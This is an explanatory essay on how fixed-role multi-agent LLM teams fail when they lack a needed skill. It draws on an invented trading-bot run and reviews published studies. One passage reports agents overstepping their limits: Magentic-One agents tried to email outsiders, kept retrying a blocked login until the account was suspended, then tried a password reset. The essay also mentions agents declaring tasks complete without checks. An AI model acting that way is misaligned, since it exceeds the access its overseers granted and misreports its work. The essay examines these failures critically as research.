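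In the invoice team, calling the programmer an accountant might prompt it to convert the Swiss francs. If it were called an "expert in document imaging" instead, it would still have no image reader and might describe invoices it has never seen.

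## How a fixed team fails when no role covers a needed skill

A role description can't supply a tool or a missing fact, so a fixed team may face a need that none of its roles covers. CAMEL's stock trader and programmer are a convenient example because their prompts state what each agent may do. The trace below is invented, but it follows the prompts that Li and colleagues published.

### A constructed trading-bot run

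In CAMEL's published conversation, the bot's rule was to buy when the sentiment score rose above 0.5 and sell when it fell below −0.5. Neither agent tested those thresholds. Suppose the programmer then writes, at the trader's request, a program that tries twenty pairs of thresholds on two years of past prices and keeps the most profitable pair.

The search creates a new need. The winning pair may have won only because it happened to fit those two years, a problem called overfitting. Suppose a worthless pair has a 5% chance of passing an ordinary significance test. If the twenty results were independent and every pair were worthless, the chance that at least one would pass is

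1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Pairs with similar thresholds make many of the same trades, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, one good result would be weak evidence. A statistician might choose the pair using the first eighteen months of prices, then measure its profit once on the last six months.

Neither role mentions such a test. The table lists each agent's options at four moments.

| Moment | What the agent may do | What it may not do |
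|---|---|---|
| The programmer delivers the search program | Add a warning about overfitting to its solution | Tell the trader to order a test |
| The trader reads the program | Instruct the programmer to write a test | Ask the programmer whether the result needs one |
| The programmer receives that instruction | Write the test, or decline and explain why | Pass the work to a statistician |
| The trader reads a refusal | Reword the instruction, move on or stop | Add a third agent |

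A warning that is too direct could end the run. CAMEL stops a run if the solving agent gives an instruction, and the programmer would be giving one by telling the trader to order a test.

The prompts also call for instructions that suit the programmer's expertise and the trader's needs. An instruction to write a statistical test in Python arguably meets both conditions, so the pair could still succeed, but the run can fail at any of five points.

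### Nobody notices the need

This failure is hard to find in a transcript. The trader receives the search program and asks for the connection to the broker, and no message mentions how many pairs the program tried or whether it set aside any prices for testing. Only a reader who already knows that the test is necessary would notice that it is missing. The missing test on past prices in CAMEL's published conversation is just as easy to overlook.

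Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, measured a related failure in single agents. Their agents could open skills, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of work, but at first saw only each skill's name and description. With only the relevant skills installed, agents using three open models opened 73.6% of them. After the researchers added 1,000 irrelevant skills, the figure fell to 27.4%, and in about half the runs the agent opened none at all. When the same models only had to choose skills from the full library and not do the task, they picked 73.9% of the relevant ones.

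The models could therefore recognise which skills a task needed, but often failed to do so while working on it. Requiring agents to plan their use of skills before starting helped only partly. On ten of the tasks, these agents named 39.9% of the relevant skills, compared with 70.6% for a separate step that only selected skills.

These agents are only loosely comparable to a team, because they had the relevant skill available and no partner to remind them of it. The comparison still suggests using a separate model call to identify the skills a task needs, rather than expecting an agent occupied with trading or programming to think of them.

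### Nobody owns it

Here the need does appear in the transcript, but no agent acts on it. The programmer might end its solution by recommending a test on later prices, and the trader might then give an instruction about something else. Both would be following their prompts, which let only the trader give instructions but don't make it responsible for checking statistics.

CAMEL's published conversation ends similarly. The programmer noted in its last solution that the function might need changes to suit the particular trading platform. The trader's next message was the end marker, so nobody discussed or made those changes.

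In a larger team, a coordinator may find that no agent's description matches a piece of work. *OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) describes this kind of gap in a system for managing energy use in buildings, which has 11 specialist agents and 72 tools. Each agent has a card listing the tools it may call. A gap exists if a required tool is on no agent's card or if no agent covers the subject of a request. For example, if every card omitted the tool for comparing costs, all 11 agents could do their jobs correctly and the comparison would still not happen. Jiang and colleagues added an optional check for such gaps, but they present it as a design feature and don't report how often gaps occurred.

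### An ill-suited role takes it

The programmer may accept the instruction and write the wrong test. For example, it might randomly assign each day either to choosing the thresholds or to testing them. This method is standard in machine learning but suits share prices badly. Neighboring days often share news and price movements, so the test days aren't really new. The warning sign in the transcript is that the programmer uses a familiar method without explaining why it fits this problem.

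An agent in an unsuitable role can still produce a correct answer. *Magentic-One* (2024) describes a team in which a coordinator directs a web-browsing agent, a file reader, a coder and a terminal that runs code. In one experiment, the researchers removed the coder and the terminal. On a task that seemed to require running a program, the file reader read the code and correctly predicted its output, though this is less reliable than running the program.

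A role description may also make an agent worse at work outside its role than the same model with no role. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that models told to act as experts in the wrong field sometimes scored lower on difficult academic questions than they did with no role.

A team that does well on one kind of task can do worse than a single model on another. In *MetaGen*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed sets of roles are brittle because tasks differ in the tools they need and the errors they tend to produce. In their tests with DeepSeek-V3, a team arranged as a tree solved 93.9% of HumanEval's programming problems, compared with 65.2% for one model answering directly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the tree scored 77.5% and the single model 89.3%. These results fit their argument, although the team's arrangement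 may matter more here than its roles.

### The owner lacks the tool

Even if the programmer writes the right test, it can't run the code or download the prices, because CAMEL's 2023 agents have no tools. The transcript would contain a program but no output. It might instead contain a request for access, as it did when CAMEL's agents each lacked the calendar they needed to book a meeting. The most misleading transcript would report a result with no tool call before it, such as a claim that the strategy passed.

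*Magentic-One*'s removal experiments come close to testing a skill gap directly, because they removed agents known to be useful. With GPT-4o on GAIA questions, removing the coder and terminal reduced performance by 21%, and removing the file reader reduced it by 39%. In most cases, the loss fell mainly on tasks that required the missing ability. However, removing an agent also removed its tools, so the experiments measure the value of the tools more than that of the role descriptions.

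Even the full team lacked some skills. The file reader converted every document to plain formatted text, so no agent could answer a question about a chart or a page's layout. It turned audio into a transcript of the speech, so the agents couldn't answer questions about music either.

### Nobody can check the result

Suppose the programmer could run its code, and the test with randomly assigned days reported a profit. The trader would see the program, the profit figure and a statement that the strategy is sound. It has no instructions on how to judge the test, and it runs on the same model that wrote the test. Its approval would appear in the transcript as thanks or the end marker, with no new evidence.

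The researchers had GPT-4o read the logs from *Magentic-One*'s team of agents and label what went wrong. One of the most common labels was for tasks that the agents marked as complete without properly checking the data. The label doesn't show whether the agents couldn't check or didn't try, and GPT-4o may have mislabelled some failures.

Instead of adding an agent, the designers could have the harness hide the last six months of prices from both agents and score the chosen thresholds on them. That check would work even if neither agent understood statistics, but the designers would have to foresee the need for it before the run.

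### Why the team may not recover

CAMEL's programmer may decline an instruction it can't carry out, and an honest refusal at least shows that a skill is missing. But the protocol has no step for recruiting a third agent, so the trader may drop the test and finish the bot without it. A person who read the transcript and understood the problem could start again with a statistician.

Other fixed teams have the same limitation. *Magentic-One* acknowledges that its team can't draw on expertise that none of its five members has. Adding more specialists in advance can distract the coordinator with agents that a task doesn't need.

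In a few cases, *Magentic-One*'s agents tried to find help outside the team. They tried to post on social media and email textbook authors, and once drafted a freedom-of-information request. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or tools, or because human observers stopped them.

The team can also discover a missing skill too late to recover. Shi and colleagues point out that in many systems the planner makes a plan, hands out the work and then waits for every agent to finish. If the need for another skill emerges midway, the planner may not learn of it until other agents have built on a faulty result.

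Some newer systems let agents pass work on. In *MeshHeal* (2026), a model infers which two abilities a task requires, and a controller compares them with those the agent has declared. An agent that is only partly suitable is told to do its own part and request a handoff for the rest, an option CAMEL's programmer does not have. However, MeshHeal's model chose from a complete list of abilities and saw examples of every type of task in the evaluation. Its prompts therefore contain no examples of tasks that need an ability outside the list, and recognising such an ability is the harder problem for a fixed team.

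Jiang's coordinator can create a specialist or give more tools to an existing one. The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar system, Captain Agent, which recruits experts as new requirements emerge. The survey also recommends keeping an up-to-date record of each agent's skills, resources and access permissions, so that a coordinator can find a replacement.

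These methods help only if something reveals that a skill is missing. The unsuitable test in the trading example runs without an error and reports a profit. CAMEL-AI's Workforce can create a new worker when a task fails, but even it would register no failure here unless a quality check rejected the result.

### How small gaps add up

A simple formula illustrates why tasks that need many skills are risky for a fixed team. It is an illustration and does not come from experimental data. Suppose a task needs k skills, and the team's roles cover each one with probability c. If a skill is uncovered, some agent improvises it successfully with probability r. The team therefore meets each need with probability c + (1 − c)r, and meets all of them with probability

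P = (c + (1 − c)r)ᵏ

The table uses c = 0.9, so the roles cover nine skills in ten on average.

| Skills needed (k) | No improvisation (r = 0) | Half succeed (r = 0.5) | Nine in ten succeed (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Suppose each task needs ten skills, and the team's roles have an independent 90% chance of covering each one. If agents can't work outside their roles, the team will lack at least one needed skill on about two tasks in three. If agents can fill nine in ten of these gaps, the chance of meeting every need rises from 35% to 90%.

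The formula assumes that covering or improvising one skill doesn't change the chance of doing so for another. In practice, gaps probably cluster. A designer who doesn't understand trading, for example, may miss loss limits, fees and overfitting all at once. In the extreme case, the roles would cover either all ten skills or none, and the chance of full coverage would be 0.9 instead of 0.35.

The independence assumption can also overstate the team's chance of success. Suppose every task needs ten skills and the team always lacks one of them. Average coverage is again 90%, but without improvisation the team never succeeds. This could happen, for example, when a team with no image reader repeatedly handles tasks that require reading images.

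The formula also assumes that an agent always succeeds at a skill its role covers. If it succeeds only with probability s, the chance of meeting each need becomes cs + (1 − c)r. With s = 0.95, c = 0.9, k = 10 and no improvisation, the chance of meeting all ten needs falls from 0.35 to 0.21.

### Can stronger models improvise?

Designers might reply that the gap shrinks as models improve. The trader and programmer run on the same model, which can probably test a trading strategy whatever role it is given. A capable model could detect the overfitting and write the test itself. In the formula, r would approach s. If the two were equal, c would drop out, and it would no longer matter whether a role covered a skill. That would solve the problem of gaps, but it would also weaken the case for dividing skills among roles.

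Liu and colleagues conclude that strong agents can sometimes work around a missing skill. In their experiments, adding 100 irrelevant skills lowered the share of relevant skills that the model GLM-5 opened by 24.6 percentage points, but its success rate barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.1%. On a smaller set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 30.9% of the relevant skills when 1,000 irrelevant ones were added, down from 81.3%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. The researchers therefore warn that success rates alone can hide a failing system.

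With no skills installed, the three open models' success rates were between 47% and 65% of what they were with only the relevant skills. These ratios, calculated from the published scores, give a rough idea of the limits of improvisation. They aren't estimates of r, because they describe whole tasks, and one task may need several skills.

Departing from instructions may do harm when a model is too weak to improvise well. In Jiang's tests, which used GPT-4o mini and smaller open models, specialists followed the coordinator's plan in 82.7% of cases. When they didn't, accuracy was 26.2% lower on average, and leaving out a tool did the most damage. Adjusting a tool's settings was the only kind of change that helped. Some of the plans may already have been poor, so the departures may not have caused all of the loss.

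The reply fails when the missing item is a tool or a permission. Suppose that a proportion t of the uncovered skills requires one that nobody on the team has. Even if the agents could improvise everything else perfectly, the chance of meeting all k needs would be at most

(1 − (1 − c)t)ᵏ

With c = 0.9, k = 10 and t = 0.3, this limit is 0.74, and a stronger model can't raise it. In the trading example, a stronger model could design an excellent test, but without prices or a way to run the code, neither agent would learn whether the strategy passed.

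General tools can make up for some missing skills. *Magentic-One*'s terminal can install programming libraries, so a missing statistics package doesn't have to stop the team. But the terminal can't provide a password, a paid data subscription or permission to use a brokerage account. An agent would have to ask a person for those, as agents in CAMEL-AI's Workforce can.

Working around a missing permission can be worse than failing the task. During *Magentic-One*'s development, a configuration error prevented the agents from logging in to a website. They kept trying until the site temporarily suspended the account, then tried to reset the password. A coordinator that can extend an agent's list of authorised tools, as Jiang's can, creates a similar risk, because a tool's absence may be a limit the designer set on purpose rather than an oversight. The coordinator could add a statistics tool on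 its own, but a person should approve access to the brokerage account.

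## What studies of failed runs have counted

In the best-known study of failed runs, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied transcripts from seven multi-agent systems, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and Magentic-One, and sorted the failures into 14 types. None of the types is for teams that lacked a needed skill, so the counts don't show how common skill gaps are.

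### How the annotators labelled the runs

For each system, Cemri and colleagues chose tasks it was meant to handle, often from the benchmark its developers had used. This suits a study of coordination, but it probably makes skill gaps rarer in the sample than in ordinary use, where people give systems tasks they weren't designed for.

The annotators first took notes on about 150 runs from five of the systems, without preset categories, and then grouped the notes into failure types. The transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent over 20 hours on this stage.

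Three annotators then labelled the same runs separately to test the definitions. Cemri and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two annotators agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. On the first five runs, κ was only 0.24, so the annotators rewrote the definitions. It was then 0.92 and 0.84 on two further sets of five runs. The published figure of 0.88 is the mean of those two values, so it is based on ten runs.

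OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of the remaining runs. Its labels matched the human ones 94% of the time, with a κ of 0.77. These figures imply about 74% agreement by chance, because most failure types are absent from most runs. The model found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83% of the failures it marked were correct. But this check used only the last five runs, which give 70 yes-or-no judgements across the 14 types, too few to show how well o1 recognises a rare type.

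*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, adds another reason for caution, because several models given the same final answers and definitions of failure still disagreed about the detailed causes.

### The 14 types and their shares

The number of failure types fell as the study grew. An early workshop paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, used four annotators and listed 18 types in four groups. The next two versions both list 14 types in three groups.

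| | Version 2 (April 2025) | Version 3 (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | More than 200 | 1,642 |
| Specification issues, later called system design issues | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Task verification | 21.3% | 23.5% |
| Disobeying a role specification | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Version 3 still includes some of the earlier shares in its diagrams, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes the group shares from version 2.

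The full breakdown below comes from version 2.

| Group | Failure type | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Repeating completed steps | 17.1% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.0% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 9.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 3.3% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 0.5% |
| Misalignment | Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 14.0% |
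| | Failing to ask for clarification | 11.7% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.2% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.3% |
| | Withholding information | 1.7% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 7.8% |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 6.8% |
| | Incorrect checks | 6.7% |

These percentages are shares of all failure labels, not of runs, and one run can have several labels. The unrounded percentages fit a total of 601 labels, of which three would be role disobedience. Version 3 has far more runs, so its 1.5% is the better estimate, but o1 may still have missed or misjudged many cases of such a rare failure.

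An agent disobeys its role specification when it ignores its assigned duties or limits, which may lead it to behave like another agent. The role flipping seen in CAMEL would count as an example. The label applies whether or not the role suited the task.

### Rewriting ChatDev's roles

Cemri and colleagues also tested whether clearer roles would help by rewriting ChatDev's role prompts while keeping the same model, GPT-4o, and the same user requests. Version 3 of their paper reports that success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, or from 8 tasks to 11. Version 2 reports the same gain of 9.4 percentage points.

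Three tasks are weak evidence. If each task ran once under each set of prompts, the coin-toss test applied earlier to ChatEval gives p = 0.25 at best. In version 2's main comparison, ChatDev without the new prompts solved 33.3% of its tasks, about the same share as the rewritten team solved here.

Besides clarifying existing duties, the new prompts included an instruction for the tester to look for edge cases (unusual inputs that a program may handle badly), according to version 3's appendix. Some of the gain may therefore have come from covering something the old roles left out.

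ChatDev's existing checks mostly concerned the code itself. As a second change, Cemri and colleagues added a step that checked the program against the aims of the task. This also raised the success rate, by 15.6 percentage points, or five tasks out of 32. That is only two tasks more than the gain from rewriting the prompts, too small a difference to show which change helped more. The result still suggests that a missing duty can matter even when every agent keeps to its role.

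### Where skill gaps could be hiding

The labels describe what annotators could see in a transcript, and a skill gap can look like several different failures.

In one run, ChatDev produced a chess program that accepted illegal moves. Its checks covered things such as whether the code compiled, but not whether the program followed the rules of chess. This failure was labeled "incomplete verification." It was a skill gap if no role's instructions called for checking the rules, but an ordinary mistake if the tester was supposed to check them and didn't.

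Another task was to build a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day. ChatDev used a short fixed list of words, and did so again after the user explicitly ruled that out. This counts as disobeying the task specification. The agents may have had no source of new words, or the programmer agent may have ignored the request.

In one failed login, a supervisor agent kept sending an email address as the username for a phone app. The phone agent had read in the app's documentation that the username was a phone number, but didn't pass this on. To someone reading only the supervisor's messages, the team would seem to lack this knowledge, even though the phone agent had it.

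Other skill gaps could be labeled as repeated steps, if an agent keeps retrying something it has no tool for, or as failures to ask for clarification, if it guesses a fact that nobody on the team can look up. Each of these types also includes many ordinary errors. Their combined share would not be an upper limit on skill gaps, because a gap that nobody noticed may have no label.

To properly count the skills that no role covered, annotators would also have to list what each task required and compare the list with every agent's instructions, tools and place in the procedure. They would have to do this for successful runs too, or they would miss the gaps that agents filled by improvising.

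A later classification, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), covers agents that belong to different owners and keep their data private. It includes a type called "undiscovered capability", which has no counterpart among Cemri's 14. Judging by its name, this type means that one agent has an ability the others never find. That would be a failure to use an available skill rather than a skill gap.

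### Failures in debates

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents respond to one another. Teams, usually of three, five or seven agents, answered questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other fields, or wrote code. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong result, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round. Models labelled these failures, and one run could have several labels.

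In about 95% of the failed debates, the agents failed to correct an error, and in 83% they made a faulty group decision, such as agreeing too early. Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, while failures to recover from errors were 2.6 times as common in the failed debates. An error can therefore be common in failed runs without causing the failures, and this also applies to the shares Cemri reported.

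Two of the labels come close to a skill gap. One is "role/access coordination failure", which Pitre and colleagues found in 393 runs, or 12%. It applies when the assigned roles, permissions, access to context or division of labour led to missing information or poor coordination. This is broader than a skill gap because it includes cases where one agent had information that another needed.

The other label applies when an agent gives no answer and the group never recovers, which happened in 739 runs, or 23%. Some of these agents probably lacked knowledge that the rest of the team lacked too. In debates on medical questions, an agent that had given no answer supplied one in the next round only 11% of the time. But the label also includes blank replies, which may be technical faults. Adding agents didn't solve the problem, which affected 37% of failed debates with seven agents, compared with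 21% of the others.

The study's experiments are better evidence about missing abilities than its labels are. On questions that require several facts, teams' failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4% when they could retrieve evidence. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect in comparisons where nothing else changed. On financial questions, for example, three teams that already had tools scored 47%, 51% and 48% without roles and 49%, 47% and 44% with them.

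Missing evidence therefore caused many failures on these questions, though the result doesn't show how often teams lack tools in general. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that their data doesn't fully cover software-development agents or tasks that depend heavily on tools, the settings where fixed roles are most common.

### Measuring whether agents keep to their roles

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, describe disobeying a role as a major failure and cite Cemri's study, although few of Cemri's labels are for role disobedience. They set out to measure role disobedience in ChatDev and reduce it by training.

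Their measure compares what each agent writes with every agent's role description. A model turns both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between agent i's messages and agent j's role. The next step turns agent i's similarities into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ)

The setting τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the shares. If every agent kept perfectly to its own role, pᵢᵢ would be 1 and all other shares would be 0. The matrix M contains the differences from this ideal, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The clarity score is

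C = 1 / (1 + ‖M‖)

Suppose two agents' messages resemble both roles equally. All four shares are 0.5, so ‖M‖ = 1 and C = 0.5. With perfect separation, C = 1.

Zhou and colleagues trained only the chief executive and chief product officer, the agents that discuss the requirements at the start of a ChatDev run. They generated practice conversations and kept those that ended with ChatDev's marker for a final decision, which they treated as a sign that neither agent had strayed into the other's role. They then trained small add-ons to the models to imitate these conversations, with a penalty of −log pᵢᵢ for messages that didn't resemble the agent's own role.

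The table shows results on 500 test cases. A case counts as overstepping if an agent left its role at least once in ten turns.

| Model | Training | Cases with overstepping | Clarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 46.4% | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Selected conversations only | 10.6% | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Selected conversations and penalty | 8.4% | 0.908 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 43.4% | 0.501 |
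| Llama 3.1 8B | Selected conversations only | 0.0% | 0.530 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Selected conversations and penalty | 0.2% | 0.853 |

Training nearly eliminated overstepping in Llama and greatly reduced it in Qwen, but most of the effect came from imitating the selected conversations. The penalty mainly raised the clarity score, which it directly rewards. Llama's agents stopped overstepping while their clarity score stayed near 0.5, so the score is a poor measure of whether agents keep to their roles.

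The overstepping rate depends on how agents format their decisions. Untrained Qwen overstepped in 46.4% of cases under one formatting rule and 67.0% under another. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agents learning to end the discussion correctly.

Zhou and colleagues also report that "task success" rose from 0.677 to 0.691 for Qwen and from 0.617 to 0.676 for Llama. This score averages the three measures that Qian and colleagues multiplied together in ChatDev's original evaluation, so it doesn't show whether the software works as intended either. On these tasks, overstepping by Qwen's agents fell from 81% to 16%. Their score rose by only 1.4 points, however, and the share of programs that ran fell from 97.1% to 95.6%, so most of the overstepping can't have done much harm by these measures.

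### Keeping to a role when the task needs something else

These studies mainly examine role adherence, which is whether agents do what their roles require. Role coverage, which is whether the roles together include everything the task needs, is a separate question, since a team can have either one without the other.

| | Some role covers the need | No role covers the need |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps to its role | The work goes as planned | The need goes unmet |
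| Agent leaves its role | Agents may duplicate or disrupt each other's work | The agent may fill the gap, or fill it badly |

In the invented trading-bot run, the trader and the programmer could follow their prompts perfectly and still never test the strategy for overfitting. A study of role disobedience would not count this as a failure. It would count one if the programmer broke its rules by telling the trader to order a test, even though that message might have saved the project.

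Training agents to keep to their roles could make skill gaps worse. Zhou's measure can't classify work as outside every role, because each agent's shares across the existing roles must add up to 1. As an invented example, suppose the programmer's usual messages have a similarity of 0.80 to its own role and 0.30 to the trader's. With τ = 0.1, its share for its own role is 0.993 and the penalty is about 0.007. If the programmer spends the conversation on statistical tests instead, the similarities might be 0.45 and 0.40. Its share then falls to 0.62 and the penalty rises to 0.47, even though it hasn't done any of the trader's work. A single unusual message would have much less effect because the measure averages over the whole conversation.

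The harm depends on how much the roles already cover. The previous section gave a team's chance of meeting each need as cs + (1 − c)r. Suppose training raises s (success within a role) and lowers r (successful improvisation), while role coverage c stays the same. The two effects cancel out when

increase in s = decrease in r × (1 − c) / c

If roles cover 90% of needs, a gain of 1 percentage point in s offsets a loss of 9 points in r. If they cover half, it offsets a loss of only 1 point. Stricter adherence to roles is therefore reasonable for a team that does the same well-understood work every day, but riskier for one that receives unfamiliar tasks. It can also prevent harm when improvising would go badly, as with the trading programmer's unsuitable test.

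Neither Zhou and colleagues nor the two studies of failed runs tested this trade-off. Zhou's experiment used ordinary software requests, and neither of the trained agents writes or tests code.

A direct test could apply the same training to the whole ChatDev team. Researchers would remove one duty, such as checking edge cases, from the role descriptions and give the team tasks that depend on it. They would then compare how often trained and untrained teams did that work anyway, and how often they did it correctly. Running both teams with the duty restored would show how much the training helps when the roles cover the task.

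## Creating or changing roles once the task is known

A system that adjusts its roles after receiving the task can change which model fills a role, the role's instructions, or which roles exist. For example, the invoice team could give the tester's role to a model that is better at arithmetic, add currency conversion to the programmer's instructions, or create a third role with a tool for reading photographs.

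### Choosing which model fills a role

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, kept the roles fixed. For each question, they chose a model for each role from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Amazon's Nova Premier and Mistral's Pixtral Large.

They applied this to two existing debate methods. In MAD, one agent argues for an answer, a second challenges it, and a moderator decides. In DMAD, the roles are different ways of reasoning, such as working step by step or writing a program.

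Before the debate starts, every model writes a trial response for every role. All the models then score these responses, including their own. If Sᵢⱼₖ is the score that reviewer k gives model j in role i, and there are m models, the average is

Aᵢⱼ = (1/m) Σₖ Sᵢⱼₖ

Each role goes to the model with the highest average score for it, and one model can be assigned several roles. The scoring criteria cover both the reasoning and how well the response performs the role. In one mathematics example, a candidate for the challenger's role agreed with the first speaker's wrong answer, and a reviewer gave it 2 out of 5. Another candidate pointed out the error and received 5.

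The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions.

| Who fills the roles | MAD | DMAD |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral in every role | 44.6% | 50.5% |
| Nova in every role | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude in every role | 54.2% | 58.9% |
| Best of three random assignments | 55.6% | 60.3% |
| Models chosen for each question | 59.2% | 66.3% |

When models were chosen for each question, teams gave 22 more correct answers than the best single-model team under MAD, and 33 more under DMAD. The paper's abstract gives gains of up to 74.8% over single-model teams, but the largest relative gain in the published results is 32.5%. Those results cover only GPQA. On two benchmarks with images, Zhang and colleagues report scores for single-model teams but not for their own method.

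The gain may not come from matching models to roles. The trial responses already contain answers, and accuracy is one of the scoring criteria, so the reviewers partly select the best answer before the debate begins. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes their output nearly repeatable, so the winning candidate would probably open the real debate with much the same argument. A useful baseline would have been to submit the answer from the highest-scoring trial response without a debate.

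The selection stage also requires many model calls. Three models and three roles require nine trial responses. In the published prompt, a reviewer scores all three candidates for a role in one reply, which adds nine more calls, for a total of 18 before the debate starts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but don't measure it, and suggest skipping the selection for very easy or very hard questions.

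Giving the roles to the model with the best individual score would not always work. On RealWorldQA, a test of understanding photographs, Pixtral scored 70.3% alone but 62.2% when it filled all three MAD roles. Claude scored about 63% in both setups.

### Rewriting roles during a run

Wang and colleagues' MetaGen changes the wording of roles and the connections between agents while the team works. For each question, an agent called the Architect first proposes three new roles, each with a name, a description, two prompt templates and a list of capabilities. Software discards any proposal that lacks required parts or contains banned words.

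The software then checks whether each role is new. Let d be the distance between two role descriptions, which is large when their meanings differ. The score for a candidate c is

S(c) = λ · min d(c, r) + (1 − λ) · min d(c, c′)

r ranges over the roles already in the library, c′ ranges over the other new candidates, and λ sets the balance between the distance to the nearest existing role and the distance to the nearest new candidate. With λ at 0.5, a candidate that is 0.6 away from the nearest existing role and 0.2 away from the nearest new candidate scores 0.4. MetaGen keeps the highest-scoring candidates above a threshold.

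This score prevents duplicates but does not measure usefulness. In the invoice team, a marine biologist would probably score higher than a currency specialist, because the biologist's description is less similar to the programmer's and the tester's. A second score therefore takes into account a role's relevance to the question and its past record. MetaGen usually picks the two highest-scoring roles, but sometimes tries others.

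The chosen roles join a small fixed team. For programming, this consists of an agent that passes on the request, a programmer and an evaluator. The run then proceeds as follows:

1. The team attempts the task.
2. MetaGen collects error messages, test results, format checks and signs of inconsistency.
3. If the attempt passes the checks, the run ends.
4. Otherwise, the Architect rewrites the prompt of a role whose messages were unhelpful. MetaGen may also switch off or replace one non-essential connection.
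5. The team tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

If a test in the invoice task showed francs added to euros, the Architect could tell the programmer to convert currencies. This is a good way to fix a gap in the instructions, as long as some test includes an invoice in francs.

MetaGen also learns from one task to the next. It saves effective new roles from successful runs and adjusts its future choices with a reward:

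R = pass − λ_cost × tokens

A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Wang and colleagues set λ_cost to 0.001 but don't give the unit for tokens. In one of their experiments, MetaGen used an average of 2,483 tokens per question. If the formula counts single tokens, a successful run of that length has a reward of about −1.48, so MetaGen would learn to avoid the choices that led to it. If it counts thousands of tokens, the token penalty lowers the reward by only about 0.002.

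Wang and colleagues tested MetaGen with DeepSeek-V3, removing one part at a time. These tests help show whether newly written roles are better than fixed ones.

| Set-up | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, shown worked examples | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| MetaGen with a fixed set of roles | 92.1% | 91.1% |
| MetaGen without changes during the run | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| MetaGen without memory of earlier tasks | 92.7% | 92.6% |
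| MetaGen without learned choices | 93.9% | 92.8% |
| Full MetaGen | 95.1% | 93.5% |

With a fixed set of roles, MetaGen did no better than a single agent given worked examples. Letting the Architect write roles raised the HumanEval score by 3 percentage points, or about five of the 164 problems. Rewriting prompts and connections during the run raised it by about four problems.

Some of the HumanEval gain may come from extra attempts. MetaGen's feedback includes test results, but Wang and colleagues don't specify whether those tests are the ones the benchmark uses for scoring. If they are, MetaGen could retry after failing a scoring test, while the single agent had only one attempt.

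MetaGen's lead over the single agent was larger on two other benchmarks. It scored 95.7% on algebra problems, compared with the single agent's 84.6%, and 94.8% compared with 85.4% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wang and colleagues didn't test the system with parts removed on these benchmarks, so we don't know how much the new roles contributed. They also don't explain how the evaluator decides whether an answer passes when there is no program to run.

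A further experiment tested how teams handle a change in the type of task, using 50 general-knowledge questions, then 50 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, then 50 programming problems. A team with frozen roles and connections got 135 of the 150 right, and MetaGen got 139. The largest difference was on the second set, where the frozen team got 40 right and MetaGen got 44. Adapting helped slightly, but the frozen team still did well on unfamiliar tasks. None of the tasks clearly required a new tool, so the change was easier than many that a real team would face.

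In a test with GPT-4, MetaGen used 1.2 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million for G-Designer, which designs the connections between agents, and 9.8 million for a team in which every agent communicates with every other. Wang and colleagues don't report token use for a single agent, and they measured accuracy in separate runs with a different model.

### Writing a whole team with AutoAgents

MetaGen adds roles to a small existing team. An earlier system, *AutoAgents* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023), uses GPT-4 to write nearly the whole team. An agent called the Planner chooses the roles for each task, whereas CAMEL's users had to guess which two occupations a task needed.

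The Planner reads the task and drafts a list of agents and a plan. Each agent's specification has four parts. The right-hand column shows what the Planner might write for an invented currency specialist in the invoice team.

| Part | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Area of expertise, goal and constraints | Convert every amount to euros and never guess a rate |
| Description | Further detail that helps with planning and checking | Knows exchange rates and rounding rules |
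| Toolset | Tools chosen from an existing list | Web search |
| Suggestions | Advice on carrying out the task | Use the rate on the invoice date and list each conversion |

Each agent gets only some of the tools because a long list could confuse it. For every step, the plan specifies at least one agent, the required input, and the expected output.

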